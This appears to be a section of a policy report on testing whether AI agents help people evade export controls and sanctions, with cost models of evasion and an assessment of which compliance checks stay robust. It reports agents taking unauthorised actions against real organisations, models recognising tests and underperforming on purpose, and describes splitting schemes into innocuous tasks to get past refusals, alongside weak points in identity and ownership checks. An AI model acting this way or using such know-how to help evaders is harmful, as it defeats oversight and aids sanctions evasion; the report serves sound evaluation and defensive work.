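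The last ability needs its own score because AI seems to help much more with desk work than with physical work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on computer-based biology problems. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, reports that AI made them about four times as accurate. In the laboratory trial *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), AI did not significantly increase the share of novices who completed the work. The two studies used different tasks and models, so the physical work may explain only part of the difference in results.

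A test built on one evasion scheme can cover only one route. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies, one of whom warned that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on the others. An evasion test should therefore include at least two kinds of scenario: a single purchase of controlled hardware, and a company that has to keep making payments for months.

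### A closed simulation

The evaluation would use invented countries, companies, goods, control lists, sanctions lists and company registers. Participants would exchange messages over a private system with no internet connection. The invented rules would work like the real ones, with product codes, destinations, listed customers and an ownership test, but the details would differ, so a successful answer would be less useful against a real bank.

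A recent accident at AISI is a good argument for running these evaluations without internet access. In July 2026, AISI gave agents open internet access during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. An agent told to buy servers for a front company could similarly write to a real distributor.

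Realistic scenarios take a long time to write. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method from the US standards agency NIST and Carnegie Mellon University. Financial-sector experts filled in a worksheet about how their firms use AI, and a language model helped expand their six uses into 107 scenarios. People reviewed the titles and descriptions first, then the users, risks and measures, and finally the full narratives. Former compliance officers and customs investigators could use the same method to write evasion scenarios, with an extra review of how much each scenario could reveal to people trying to evade controls.

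The invented records also have to agree with one another. When Gosland and colleagues built artificial bank data for the FCA, they generated customers, accounts and transactions together, because laundering patterns mean little if the links between these records are wrong. The data still had some oddities, such as customers with unusually many accounts. In an evasion test, a flaw like this might lead an officer to refuse an honest company.

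Gosland and colleagues also checked that some of their laundering patterns were easy to find and others hard. Evasion scenarios need a similar range of difficulty. If every unaided participant succeeded, AI could not raise the success rate. If nearly everyone failed with or without AI, detecting a difference would require an impractical number of participants.

### Who plays the seller and the bank

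Experienced compliance professionals would be the best people to play the seller's and the bank's officers. Most of the files they review should come from lawful customers, since officers who knew every customer was an evader would refuse them all. If one file in ten were illicit, the officers would still see far more evasion than they do at work, but they would lose lawful business by refusing at random. They would also lose pay if the evaluator paid them for approving lawful orders as well as stopping illicit ones.

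The evaluator should also report how many lawful customers the officers turned away. A company would not long accept officers who stop 80 percent of evaders but also refuse 60 percent of lawful customers.

Professional time is expensive. If a test had 250 schemes, and one officer at the seller and one at the bank each spent three hours on every scheme, the schemes alone would take 1,500 hours, and reviewing lawful files would add more. Having AI models play the officers would be much cheaper.

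Good evidence shows that models are imperfect stand-ins for people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulators played customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The best simulator scored 76 out of 100 for resembling people, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulators were too cooperative, gave all their information at once and seldom objected to the agent's mistakes, so agents succeeded more often than with real people. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers.

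Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that changing the model that played the customer shifted an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Simulated customers made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

A model playing a compliance officer might err differently, and it could easily be too wary if told to be suspicious. But an error of nine points would be serious in a test designed to detect a difference of 20. Before using a model as an officer, the evaluator should have it and several professionals judge the same files. The model would qualify if it agreed with the professionals on approvals, refusals and follow-up questions about as closely as they agreed with one another. Professionals should still handle a random share of the schemes, in case the model is easier to fool in a long exchange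 than with a finished file.

### People alone, people with AI, and an agent alone

The test would compare people working alone, people working with an AI system, and an agent working alone. Comparing the two human groups would measure uplift, and the agent's results would show whether an evader could do without a skilled clerk. Officers should not know which group they are dealing with. Each officer should see the same number of cases from each group, so that an unusually strict officer affects all three equally.

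Researchers cannot recruit real smugglers, and Paskov and colleagues point out that stand-ins have different motives and face different risks. Export sales staff, freight clerks and purchasing managers would be better stand-ins than students, because many defendants in the smuggling cases already ran trading businesses. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises measuring participants' expertise and experience with AI before assigning them to groups. Researchers can then randomize separately among people with similar experience.

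People working alone would have ordinary templates and a search engine with its AI answers turned off. Hong and colleagues enforced a similar restriction by providing laptops and blocking AI tools on the devices and the network. Only four of the 76 people in their no-AI group later reported using AI for the study, and all four said they used it occasionally.

Other trials may be less successful at this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI safety tests, warns that participants may use AI at home, especially if they can earn a bonus. Hidden use would make the measured uplift too small. Some of the practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest an amnesty at the end of a study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing pay.

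A comparison group without AI is becoming unrealistic because so many office workers now use AI, but it would still be a useful fixed baseline for comparing results across years. Evaluators who mainly want to know what a new model adds could instead give the comparison group an older open-weight model.

The scheme should run for about four weeks, so that officers have time to return to earlier answers. Longer trials are feasible, as Hong and colleagues' lasted eight weeks. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) tested an AI system's ability to keep up a deception for a week. In that study, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners without knowing that one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About 46 percent did so for the AI and 18 percent for the human.

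Those percentages represent only about ten and four people, and the two partners recommended different apps. Volunteers who expected a friendly chat were also easier to persuade than a compliance officer would be. The experiment is better evidence that such a test is practical than that an AI would succeed at it.

The model version should stay fixed throughout the evaluation. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing more requests after an update, which would have made results from before and after the update impossible to compare.

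### What to score

The main score would be completion without detection, meaning that the seller ships the goods, the bank processes the payment and no officer has reported the customer by the end of the test. Officers could report a customer even after approving the order, as they can in real life.

The evaluator would also record the stage at which each attempt was detected, because a pass-or-fail score can miss differences in partial progress. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 5.2 percent of people with AI and 6.6 percent of those without it completed the main sequence of tasks. But when the researchers split the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group had completed 21 of them.

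Getting further is not always better for an evader, though, because someone caught after paying for the goods may lose more than someone refused after the first email. The evaluator therefore needs to record the human hours and money spent, which the shell-company email experiments did not measure. The hours should include time spent instructing the agent and correcting its mistakes. Participants would use an invented budget to pay set prices for company registrations, storage and people to attend meetings. Their real spending on the AI model would count too.

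Evaluators should measure refusals separately. Suppose a model refuses to take part in 70 percent of schemes and completes half of the others. Its overall success rate is 15 percent, below the 20 percent that unaided people might achieve. If someone found a way around the refusals and the model still completed half of the schemes it attempted, its overall rate would rise to 50 percent. Evaluators should therefore test the model both as the public can use it and with its safeguards disabled. Hong and colleagues used models with their safety classifiers off. Some of the refusal tests should split the scheme into ordinary office tasks, since few of its steps look criminal on their own.

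Defenders should also have access to the same AI. In half the schemes, the officers could use it to search the invented registers, compare a customer's answers and suggest questions. An uplift of 20 points against unaided officers might shrink or disappear against officers with AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that testing whether one effect depends on another takes about four times as many participants. This part of the test might therefore have to rely mainly on agents as evaders and validated models as officers.

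### How many participants

Suppose that 20 percent of people working alone complete the scheme undetected, and that the evaluator wants to be able to detect an increase to 40 percent with AI. The usual standard is an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size (the test's power) at the 5 percent significance level. The number needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² / (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 81.1

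The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 from the power, and 0.3 is the average of the two success rates. Rounding up gives 82 people per group, or 164 across the two human groups. The table shows how the number changes under other assumptions.

| Success rates | Other assumptions | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | None | 82 |
| 20% and 40% | 16% drop out and count as failures | 105 |
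| 20% and 40% | Significance level of 0.5% | 139 |
| 5% and 10% | None | 435 |

In Hong and colleagues' study, 16 percent of participants left early or missed too many sessions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a 0.5 percent significance level for new claims, because early false results could mislead a young field.

A test with 164 people is realistic, since Hong and colleagues had 153 participants and RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* had 157. The main risk is misjudging the success rates in advance. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, but both groups did far worse. They estimated afterwards that their trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The evaluator should therefore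 run a pilot to measure how often people succeed without AI before recruiting everyone else.

Having the agent attempt 82 schemes would require little beyond the officers' time. But 82 attempts at one scenario would give a precise result for that scenario only. It would be better to spread the attempts over about 20 scenarios and give the human groups the same ones.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that studies of this kind have no objectively optimal sample size and should aim to understand how different people work with AI. It adds that a study can take weeks or months, while AI systems change very quickly. Close observation suits a pilot, but a government deciding whether to require new checks would also want to know whether an apparent rise from 20 to 40 percent could be due to chance. A reasonable compromise is to rerun the agent schemes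 for each major new model and repeat the tests with human groups every year or two.

### Agents that recognise the test

Models are fairly good at noticing when they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, a model would rank the test transcript as more test-like between 76 and 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest model in each company's family did best, so current models are probably better still. A test set in a world of invented countries would be especially easy to recognise.

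An agent that recognises it is being tested could bias the results in either direction. It might refuse because it thinks someone is watching, cooperate because it assumes nobody can get hurt, or deliberately do badly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. That finding is mildly reassuring, but it does not cover models that recognise a test without saying so.

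The evaluator could tell half of the agents that the world is simulated and compare their results with the others'. A large difference would suggest that the test does not predict behaviour in real use. A small difference would be harder to interpret, because the other agents might have worked out that the world is simulated. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a test's results with a measure of how easily it can be recognised as a test.

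### Past cases in the training data

Agents' training data probably covers many of the prosecutions, including what gave the defendants away. That is acceptable in a test because a real evader's agent would have the same background. It becomes a problem when a scenario is so close to a known case that the agent, or a model playing an officer, recalls how the case ended. Zhao and colleagues reduce this risk in their compliance benchmark by generating new scenarios for each run from the same underlying rules, and an evasion test could do the same.

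### Replaying closed cases

Replaying closed cases would help check whether the simulated officers are realistic. The evaluator would change the names, goods and countries, mix the cases with lawful files, and give the officers only what the real staff knew at the time. The closed cases should include orders that real checks stopped, such as the English group's attempt to buy 750 servers, and orders that got through, such as Vorago's sale of memory chips to a Bulgarian customer who kept changing his story. If the simulated officers stopped every case of both kinds, they would be warier than the real staff were.

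There are too few well-documented cases for a precise check. If the officers were tested on ten orders that real staff had stopped, and they stopped nine, their true rate could be anywhere from about 55 percent to nearly 100 percent. Banks and exporters could add cases by sharing their own records, with names removed, of attempts they turned away early, which seldom reach court.

Replays also cannot reproduce everything that exposed the real schemes, such as the informant and the undercover agent in Houston. A participant who completes the scheme has passed the seller's and the bank's checks, but might still have been caught in real life. Evaluators should therefore report success as passing those checks, not as an estimate of how many smugglers would escape.

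### Safety and law

Nobody in the test should file anything with a real authority or approach a real bank, seller or company register without its permission. False statements can be a crime even when made for research. A bank that wanted to test its own staff could authorise the test in writing and keep it within its own systems.

The participants and officers are human subjects, so an ethics board should approve the study. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* describes a study that had approval to deceive its volunteers, with researchers reviewing the conversations twice a day and letting people delete their data once they knew the truth. An evasion test would need less deception, because everyone could know that the companies were invented, and officers would only have to accept not knowing which messages came from an AI.

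The evaluator should publish only aggregate results, including success rates, the broad stages at which attempts were detected, and the hours and money spent. Before Hong and colleagues published, an advisory board with experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks and gave its approval. A board for an evasion test could include a bank regulator, an export-control official and someone who has prosecuted evasion cases. If the test found a weakness in a common procedure, the evaluator should tell the banks and sellers that rely on that procedure before telling the public.

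Paskov and colleagues describe reporting in tiers, with more detail for readers the researchers have reason to trust. For example, outside researchers might receive the scoring rules and anonymised scores, while only a few people under contract could read the transcripts. The same restrictions should apply to the agent's software and instructions.

### The risk of writing a manual

A critic could object that the test would produce a manual for evasion. Its records would show which explanations satisfied experienced compliance officers, whereas court files mostly describe schemes that failed. A persuasive explanation could still be useful elsewhere with the product codes and country names changed, and restricted files sometimes leak.

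The main reply is that evaders can already learn from real sellers, whose questions and refusals show them what to change next time. Banks and exporters have no comparable way to find out whether a new AI model makes their checks easier to pass. The invented rules and restricted transcripts would reduce what an evader could gain from the test, and defenders would need only the aggregate results to see which kinds of check were failing.

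This reply is convincing only if the evaluator avoids building a better evasion tool than already exists. Each agent should get one attempt at a scheme, using general-purpose software, and nobody should train it on the officers' decisions. The results would then understate what a determined group could achieve with months of practice, but that is probably acceptable. An evaluator that cannot keep the transcripts secure should leave out the simulated officers and test only whether agents can apply the rules and keep their facts consistent.

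## Whether AI agents lower the cost of evasion

An evaluation like this would measure how much labour an agent saves and how often its schemes get past the checks. But evaders also pay intermediaries and mark-ups on goods they cannot buy openly, and they lose money, goods or their freedom when a scheme fails. Nobody seems to have published figures for the desk labour in a whole scheme. The evidence on intermediaries' fees, mark-ups and losses from failed schemes comes from court records, trade statistics and black-market prices.

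### Payments to intermediaries

The best data on commissions concern money laundering. *Name Your Price* (Nazzari and Favarin, 2026) collects the fees that professional launderers charged in 88 large US criminal cases between 2007 and 2024. The median fee was 8 percent of the money laundered. Launderers charged 7 percent for proceeds from drug trafficking and fraud, but 26 percent for proceeds from cybercrime.

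Ferwerda (2026) points out in *The money laundering market* that these fees may cover different amounts of work. One launderer might charge 7 percent just to carry cash over a border, while another charges more but handles the whole process. If drug money went through four steps at 7 percent each, the fees would take about a quarter of it, roughly the same share as for cybercrime proceeds.

People who do the physical work often earn little. Christina Chapman charged North Korean IT workers about 1 percent of what their employers paid. Semafor describes a Chinese student who received $600 for carrying six Nvidia chips, each worth tens of thousands of dollars, through Singapore customs.

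Intermediaries charge more when they face more risk. Commissions on Russian payments to China, for example, rose when the United States threatened foreign banks. The "China Track" network later reportedly charged less than a tenth of the peak rate. The paperwork for a payment probably changed far less.

Public accounts of the chip cases include little information about profit margins. In the Janford case, for example, the Department of Justice reports the payments from China but not what the group paid for its chips.

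### Mark-ups on chips

In 2024, smuggled chips were fairly cheap in China. More than 70 distributors advertised them openly, and a server with eight high-end chips cost around $300,000, according to Semafor. Greg Lui allegedly paid about $281,000 per server in California that January. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* reports that renting a server with Nvidia's A100 chips cost about $6 an hour in China and $10 in the United States.

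Prices have since risen sharply. *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at $1 million in China* (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026) gives prices for late 2025 and April 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* covers the following months. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) and *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) give prices for November.

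| Date | B300 server in China | US price | Chinese price as a multiple of the US price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About $590,000 | About $500,000 | 1.2 | Pan and colleagues |
| April 2026 | About $1 million | About $550,000 | 1.9 | Pan and colleagues |
| June 2026 | Over $1.1 million | Nearly $400,000 | 2.8 | Tom's Hardware |
| 9 November 2026 | $2.8 million | Not given | Not given | Downing |
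| 26 November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | Not given | 5 to 6 | Ferreira |

These are traders' prices, sometimes only asking prices, and the sources may not describe identical machines. But the increase is too large for such differences to explain.

Pan and colleagues' sources partly attribute the increase up to April to the Super Micro prosecution and the wider crackdown on smuggling, which reduced supply. They also mention strong demand from Chinese technology companies and uncertainty over H200 exports. The mark-up therefore includes both the cost of smuggling servers and scarcity profits for anyone who still has some to sell.

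November's price gap is especially informative because chips were becoming easier to find outside China. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that sellers offered thousands of B300s after the new remote-access rule took effect. The chips were meant for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Rental prices in other Asian countries dipped while servers in China sold at several times the US price, which suggests that getting hardware into China was the main obstacle.

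The mark-up grew over the past year, while AI agents were improving quickly. If agents had made smuggling much cheaper, one might have expected the mark-up to shrink. Its growth is only weak evidence against a large effect, because demand and enforcement also increased, and it might have grown even more without agents.

### What Russia pays for controlled goods

Russia also pays more for export-controlled goods. A Bank of Finland study found that Chinese exporters raised their prices for such goods by 87 percent for Russia between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for other customers (reported in Fortune 2025). The value of China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose by 76 percent while the quantity fell by 13 percent, so the average price doubled. Turkish exporters charged Russia 25 to 55 percent more than they charged others.

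Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), of the Kyiv School of Economics' KSE Institute, find in *Russia Pays China a Growing Premium for War-Critical Technology* that the premium is still growing. The institute's full analysis, *CHP Q2 2026 Report* (2026), cautions that the results depend heavily on how researchers combine different products, treat outliers and choose a benchmark price. An average price can also rise because Russia has started buying better bearings.

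AI-written documents would do little to reduce this premium, since many of these sales involve no deception. Much of the premium probably reflects Russia's limited choice of suppliers and the difficulty of paying them. An agent could help more by finding other sellers and comparing their quotes, as the Moscow procurement manager's browser agents did, because a buyer with several quotes is harder to overcharge.

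### Whether regulation has made laundering dearer

Nazzari and Reuter (2025) reviewed the research in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* and found no evidence that laundering had become harder or more expensive after decades of bank regulation. They did find that the system helps investigators build cases against criminal enterprises.

They attribute part of the failure to banks, which can profit from the customers they are supposed to report. Virtually every large American and western European bank has paid a fine for money-laundering violations, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025). An evader with a cooperative bank has less need for a convincing cover story, whether a person or an AI agent writes it.

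A study of the Caribbean was more favourable to regulation. Caribbean countries tightened supervision between 2008 and 2015, which made laundering through offshore centres harder and more expensive, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2026). But some of the activity seems to have moved to the United States. RFBerlin's *When Offshore Money Comes Home* reports that US counties more exposed to the reforms lost offshore links and gained new businesses, especially cash-intensive ones with few workers and high revenue per worker.

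The two findings are compatible, because regulation can make one route expensive without raising the overall price much if launderers can switch to another. Ferwerda considers it unclear whether stricter rules have raised the price at all, because data on past prices are so poor.

Honest customers may bear more of the cost. *Clean Money, High Costs?* (Stebunovs, 2025) found that money-laundering risk raised the cost of cross-border payments more in advanced economies with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement.

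If checks have added little to the price of laundering, launderers cannot save much by using AI to defeat those checks. Sanctions may be different, because the temporary rise in Russian commissions suggests that a credible threat to a bank can quickly raise the price of evasion.

### Losses when a scheme fails

The average US sentence for money laundering was 69 months in fiscal year 2025, according to the US Sentencing Commission's *Money Laundering FY25*. In the Janford case, prosecutors also want the court to confiscate 50 H200s, which would be worth about $1.75 million at $35,000 each.

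The average sentence covers only people who were convicted. Public Accountant's *How effective is AML regulation at reducing money laundering?* (2025) cites research that puts a US launderer's risk of conviction below 5 percent. The organiser may also face less risk of punishment than the helpers. Someone who directs a scheme from China may lose only the goods, while a reseller in Florida could go to prison.

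### An illustrative model

A simple formula can combine labour, losses and the chance of success:

cost per success = (a + (1 − P) × L) / P

Here a is the labour cost of one attempt, L is the loss when an attempt fails, and P is the chance of passing every check. An evader needs 1/P attempts on average for each success, and loses L on each one that fails. This calculation excludes commissions and the normal price of the goods.

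Suppose a scheme has to pass five independent checks, with a 0.8 chance of passing each. The chance of passing all five, P, is then 0.8^5, or about 0.33. If an attempt takes $20,000 of labour (400 hours at $50 an hour) and a failure costs $500,000, each success costs about $1.09 million on average. Only about $61,000 of that is labour.

The table shows what happens if an agent cuts the labour cost to $1,000 under different assumptions. All the inputs are invented except the $7.6 million, which Lui allegedly paid for one order of 27 servers.

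| Assumptions | Cost with $20,000 of labour | Cost with $1,000 of labour | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five checks passed at 0.8; failure costs $500,000 | $1.09 million | $1.03 million | 5% |
| The same, but the agent also raises one pass rate to 0.99 | $1.09 million | $735,000 | 32% |
| Five checks passed at 0.8; failure costs $7.6 million | $15.65 million | $15.60 million | 0.4% |
| 95% chance of passing all checks; failure costs $500,000 | $47,000 | $27,000 | 42% |
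| Five checks passed at 0.8; failure costs nothing | $61,000 | $3,100 | 95% |

Raising one pass rate to 0.99 without saving any labour would cut the cost by 28 percent, so persuading one more bank or seller is worth much more than doing the paperwork for free. Labour matters most where failure costs little or is rare. A buyer who emails sellers of shell companies has to make about ten approaches to get one offer but loses nothing when a firm refuses, so the cost of this step falls almost in proportion to the cost of labour.

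Black-market prices offer a rough check on these assumptions. A loss of $500,000 is about the US price of one B300 server. In late 2025, a smuggler could earn at most about $90,000 by selling that server in China, far less than the $1.09 million in the first row. Smuggling continued anyway, so the real pass rates were probably higher or the losses smaller. A smuggler who lost the server after every failure would have needed to succeed about 85 percent of the time to break even, before labour costs.

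At an 85 percent success rate, $20,000 of labour would be about a fifth of the cost of smuggling one server. If the same paperwork covered 27 servers, labour would be about 1 percent of the total cost. Making that labour free would therefore help a small reseller much more than a large operation.

The mark-up has a larger effect than either. At November's top asking price, a smuggler could earn about $2.8 million on one server and break even with a success rate of only about 15 percent. Higher prices in China probably did more to make smuggling attractive this year than any saving on clerks.

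### When in the scheme a check comes

The formula uses the same cost for every failure, but an evader loses much less when a seller ignores an email than when a customs officer seizes the servers. Suppose that failing any of the first three checks wastes only the labour, while failing either of the last two costs $500,000. If the probability of passing each of the five checks is 0.8, the cost per success falls to about $342,000. Cutting labour to $1,000 reduces it to $284,000, a saving of 17 percent.

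The further savings then depend heavily on which pass rate the agent improves. Raising one of the first three to 0.99 would save less than another $1,000, because the additional schemes that got through the early checks would fail just as often at the later ones, where the evader has money at stake. Raising one of the last two to 0.99 would bring the cost down to about $134,000.

Agents seem more likely to help a buyer pass early checks, which mostly involve correspondence, than a later inspection of the hardware. But some late checks also depend on documents. For example, a bank may question a payment after the buyer has ordered the goods, and a good answer at that point could help the buyer a lot.

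### Skilled people or trusted people

One of the two main views of how much AI will matter is that a shortage of skilled people limits evasion, so software with the same skills would lead to many more schemes. Arnold's predictions about automated front companies rely partly on this view. Levi and Soudijn (2020), in *Understanding the laundering of organized crime money*, similarly suggest that a shortage of professional launderers may limit how far criminals can expand.

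The other view is that trust, premises and risk determine the price, and Ferwerda's analysis mostly supports it. Criminals have to hand their money to a launderer and cannot sue if it disappears. The launderer does not know how closely the police are watching the customer. Both therefore prefer to deal with people they already know, and a launderer with few known competitors can charge a high price.

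An AI agent could search for intermediaries, but asking strangers to break the law is dangerous. In the 1980s, the Medellín drug cartel struggled to find launderers and ended up using a service run by undercover American investigators. Searching is safer when the request looks lawful. Ferwerda gives the example of a criminal who visits one estate agent after another until one accepts the business. With AI agents, that kind of search could take much less effort.

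AI could also reduce prices by helping criminals launder money themselves. If professional launderers charge too much, customers prefer to take the risk of doing it on their own. A criminal with competent advice from a model on accounts, invoices and company law might need a professional less often. The professional would still have a licence, a reputation and contacts that the model could not provide.

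Even a large fall in commissions might have little effect on final prices. Public Accountant quotes an estimate by Peter Reuter and Edwin Truman that doubling the cost of laundering from 5 to 10 percent would raise the retail price of cocaine and heroin by only about 1.25 percent, because the high-level dealers who need launderers receive no more than a quarter of that price. By the same arithmetic, halving the cost from 10 to 5 percent would lower the retail price by about 1.25 percent. Likewise, an 8 percent commission is small next to a fivefold mark-up on a server.

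The skills view is more convincing for newcomers than for experienced brokers. If a newcomer had a 0.5 chance of passing each of the five checks, a success would cost about $16 million in the original model, so few would try. If an agent raised each chance to 0.8 and cut labour to $1,000, the cost would fall by 94 percent to $1.03 million, the same as for an experienced evader with an agent. But if the agent helped with only three of the checks, a success would still cost about $3.4 million.

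An agent cannot supply the trading history, capital or contacts that get an experienced broker past the other two. Evaluators should therefore test novices as well as people who already work in trade, because an average across both groups could hide a large uplift for novices.

### More schemes per person

Even if each evasion scheme costs nearly as much as before, a broker using AI agents could run more schemes. The number would rise if the broker had been limited by a lack of skilled labour, rather than by a lack of money or willingness to take risks.

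Running more schemes also raises the risk of exposure. Suppose each scheme has a 95 percent chance of going unnoticed, and any discovery would lead back to the broker. The chance of avoiding discovery altogether is 86 percent with three schemes and 21 percent with thirty. A broker living beyond the reach of American courts might accept those odds, but a reseller in California probably would not.

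More schemes could also overwhelm the people who review them. Dutch banks employ 13,000 compliance officers, and their reports of suspicious activity more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, according to Coda Story. The annual cost rose by almost 17 percent over the same period, to €1.6 billion, so the cost per report fell by more than 40 percent. The banks may have become more efficient, or their staff may have spent less time on each case.

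If overloading reviewers raised one check's pass rate from 0.8 to 0.9 in the original model, an evader whose labour costs $1,000 would pay about $859,000 per success, 21 percent less than at the start. Evaders who did not use AI would also benefit from overworked reviewers, so this is one of the more plausible ways agents could affect the whole market.

AI agents are most likely to lower the cost of evasion where reviewers handle many small cases, as in bank screening. A manufacturer that sells servers by the hundred can examine every large order from a new customer and delay suspicious orders when it is busy, but a bank is under more pressure to process payments quickly.

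### Mistakes, records and cheaper detection

The savings from cheap labour are easy to lose. In the original model, a fall in one check's pass rate from 0.80 to 0.77 would cancel the benefit of cutting labour from $20,000 to $1,000. An agent could cause such a fall by giving a bank and a seller different dates. It could also repeat the same mistake in every company it manages, so that investigators who notice it once can find the other companies.

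Records of the agent's work could also cancel the saving by raising the cost of a failure, L. An increase from $500,000 to about $528,000 would be enough. An evader who runs a model privately would face less of this risk.

Defenders can also use AI to lower the pass rate. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard, 2025) describes a prototype that sorts alerts, assembles a case and drafts a suspicious-transaction report in less than a minute, compared with about two hours for a person. In the paper's example, a small gaming company with 450,000 alerts a year would need more than 480 full-time staff to review them by hand, or six to eight people to supervise a model that costs about $600 a year.

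Axelsen and colleagues call these estimates illustrative. They did not measure how many real crimes the system would find, and the system escalated few cases at the threshold they tried. A bank would also have to pay for testing and integration, so its total costs would be much higher than the model fees.

Faster reporting could move the backlog from banks to investigators. In Denmark, firms submitted more than 80,000 reports in 2023, and fewer than half received any follow-up, according to Axelsen and colleagues. US financial institutions filed more than 3.6 million reports in 2022, and only a fraction led to investigations or convictions. More reports of the same quality would hardly deter evaders. The same software would do more to hinder evasion if banks used it to decide which accounts to examine before the money leaves.

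## Which compliance checks remain robust

Some checks would weaken more than others if paperwork became easier to produce and reviewers were overworked. A useful test is whether a check could still stop a sale if the buyer's documents were flawless. An agent that writes well enough can defeat a check that depends only on what the buyer writes. A check is more robust if it depends on a physical object, on confirmation from whoever issued a document, or on a person who would be liable for lying.

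These kinds of evidence vary in strength. Physical objects are expensive to fake, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly found when they needed thousands of replica servers. An issuer's confirmation is reliable only if the checker has a reliable way to reach the issuer. If a compliance officer phones a number on the buyer's website, an AI agent might answer. Liable people may be the cheapest to obtain, since the director of the New Zealand shell company signed documents for $15 each. A person's liability offers little protection if they don't understand the risk or live beyond the reach of the courts.

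### End-user statements

In an end-user statement, the buyer declares who will use the goods, where and for what. Smugglers allegedly lied about the buyer or the destination in all seven chip cases, apparently with little trouble and without AI, so an agent would make such lies only slightly easier.

The statement is still useful because a false one is evidence of intent in court, and because later checks can compare the statement with the payment, the delivery address and the hardware. Arnold recommends that banks use AI to look for contradictions in trade documents, which would catch careless evaders but probably not an agent that had kept its story consistent.

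A statement is harder to forge when a government can confirm it. For many licensed exports to China, US rules require an end-user statement from the Chinese commerce ministry. An official can ask the ministry whether it issued the document, though this helps only if the ministry wants the control to work.

### List screening

Screening is fairly robust against people and companies already on a list, as the regulators' tests suggest, and language models should improve it further.

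Screening does little against new front companies, which AI agents could make easier to set up and run. Governments can respond by listing addresses and intermediaries as well as companies, as BIS has done in Hong Kong, but only after someone has noticed a pattern.

### Who owns the buyer

To find out who owns a company, sellers and banks ask for an ownership chart and check it against registers and commercial databases. The results matter only if a rule depends on ownership. OFAC has such a rule for sanctions, but BIS has suspended its equivalent for the Entity List until 10 January 2027.

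An exporter may therefore correctly identify a listed parent and still be free to sell many goods to its subsidiary. The gap is smaller for AI chips, because exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another embargoed country, as the Bureau of Industry and Security notes in its November rule.

The US government itself collects little information about who owns companies. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury bureau FinCEN. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, leaving the requirement only for foreign companies registered to do business there. The exemption covers small American resellers like those in the Florida and California smuggling cases, but reporting might not have exposed them because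 they allegedly lied about customers and destinations, not about their ownership.

Arnold expects AI to design ownership chains that run through several countries and include invented people, though the paper cites no sanctions case in which this has happened. AI could also help investigators. According to *CBS Investigation* (Faisal, 2026), CBS News traced the Chinese owners of two Californian chip buyers through dozens of corporate filings and court records. A model could do much of that reading for a compliance team much faster. But it can trace ownership only as far as the records go, and if the last recorded owner is a hired stand-in, the chain will look complete.

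### Identity checks at company registers

A register that publishes whatever companies submit is little more reliable than the buyer's own statement. Britain has tried to make its register more reliable by verifying identities. Since 18 November 2025, new directors and new owners with significant control have had to prove who they are. People who already held these positions had a year to comply. Identities can be verified through a government service that compares a face with an identity document, or through an authorised agent such as an accountant or company-formation firm.

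Identity verification should keep out Mr Jesus Christ of "Heaven", whom the old British register accepted, but it would not have kept out the Burger King worker in Auckland, who was a real person. It establishes that a named director exists, but not whether that director makes the decisions or whether the declared owner is holding the shares for someone else.

AI could weaken such a check through deepfakes or through the trick Anthropic recorded, in which a criminal took over identity checks that real people had completed. The authorised agents are another weak point. They belong to the same industry as the firms in the shell-company experiments, about one in ten of which offered a company without asking for identification. British agents face supervision and penalties, so the rate among them should be lower, but a determined buyer needs to find only one agent that doesn't ask. Both rounds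 of the experiments predate the British rule, so repeating them with British firms would be a good way to test it.

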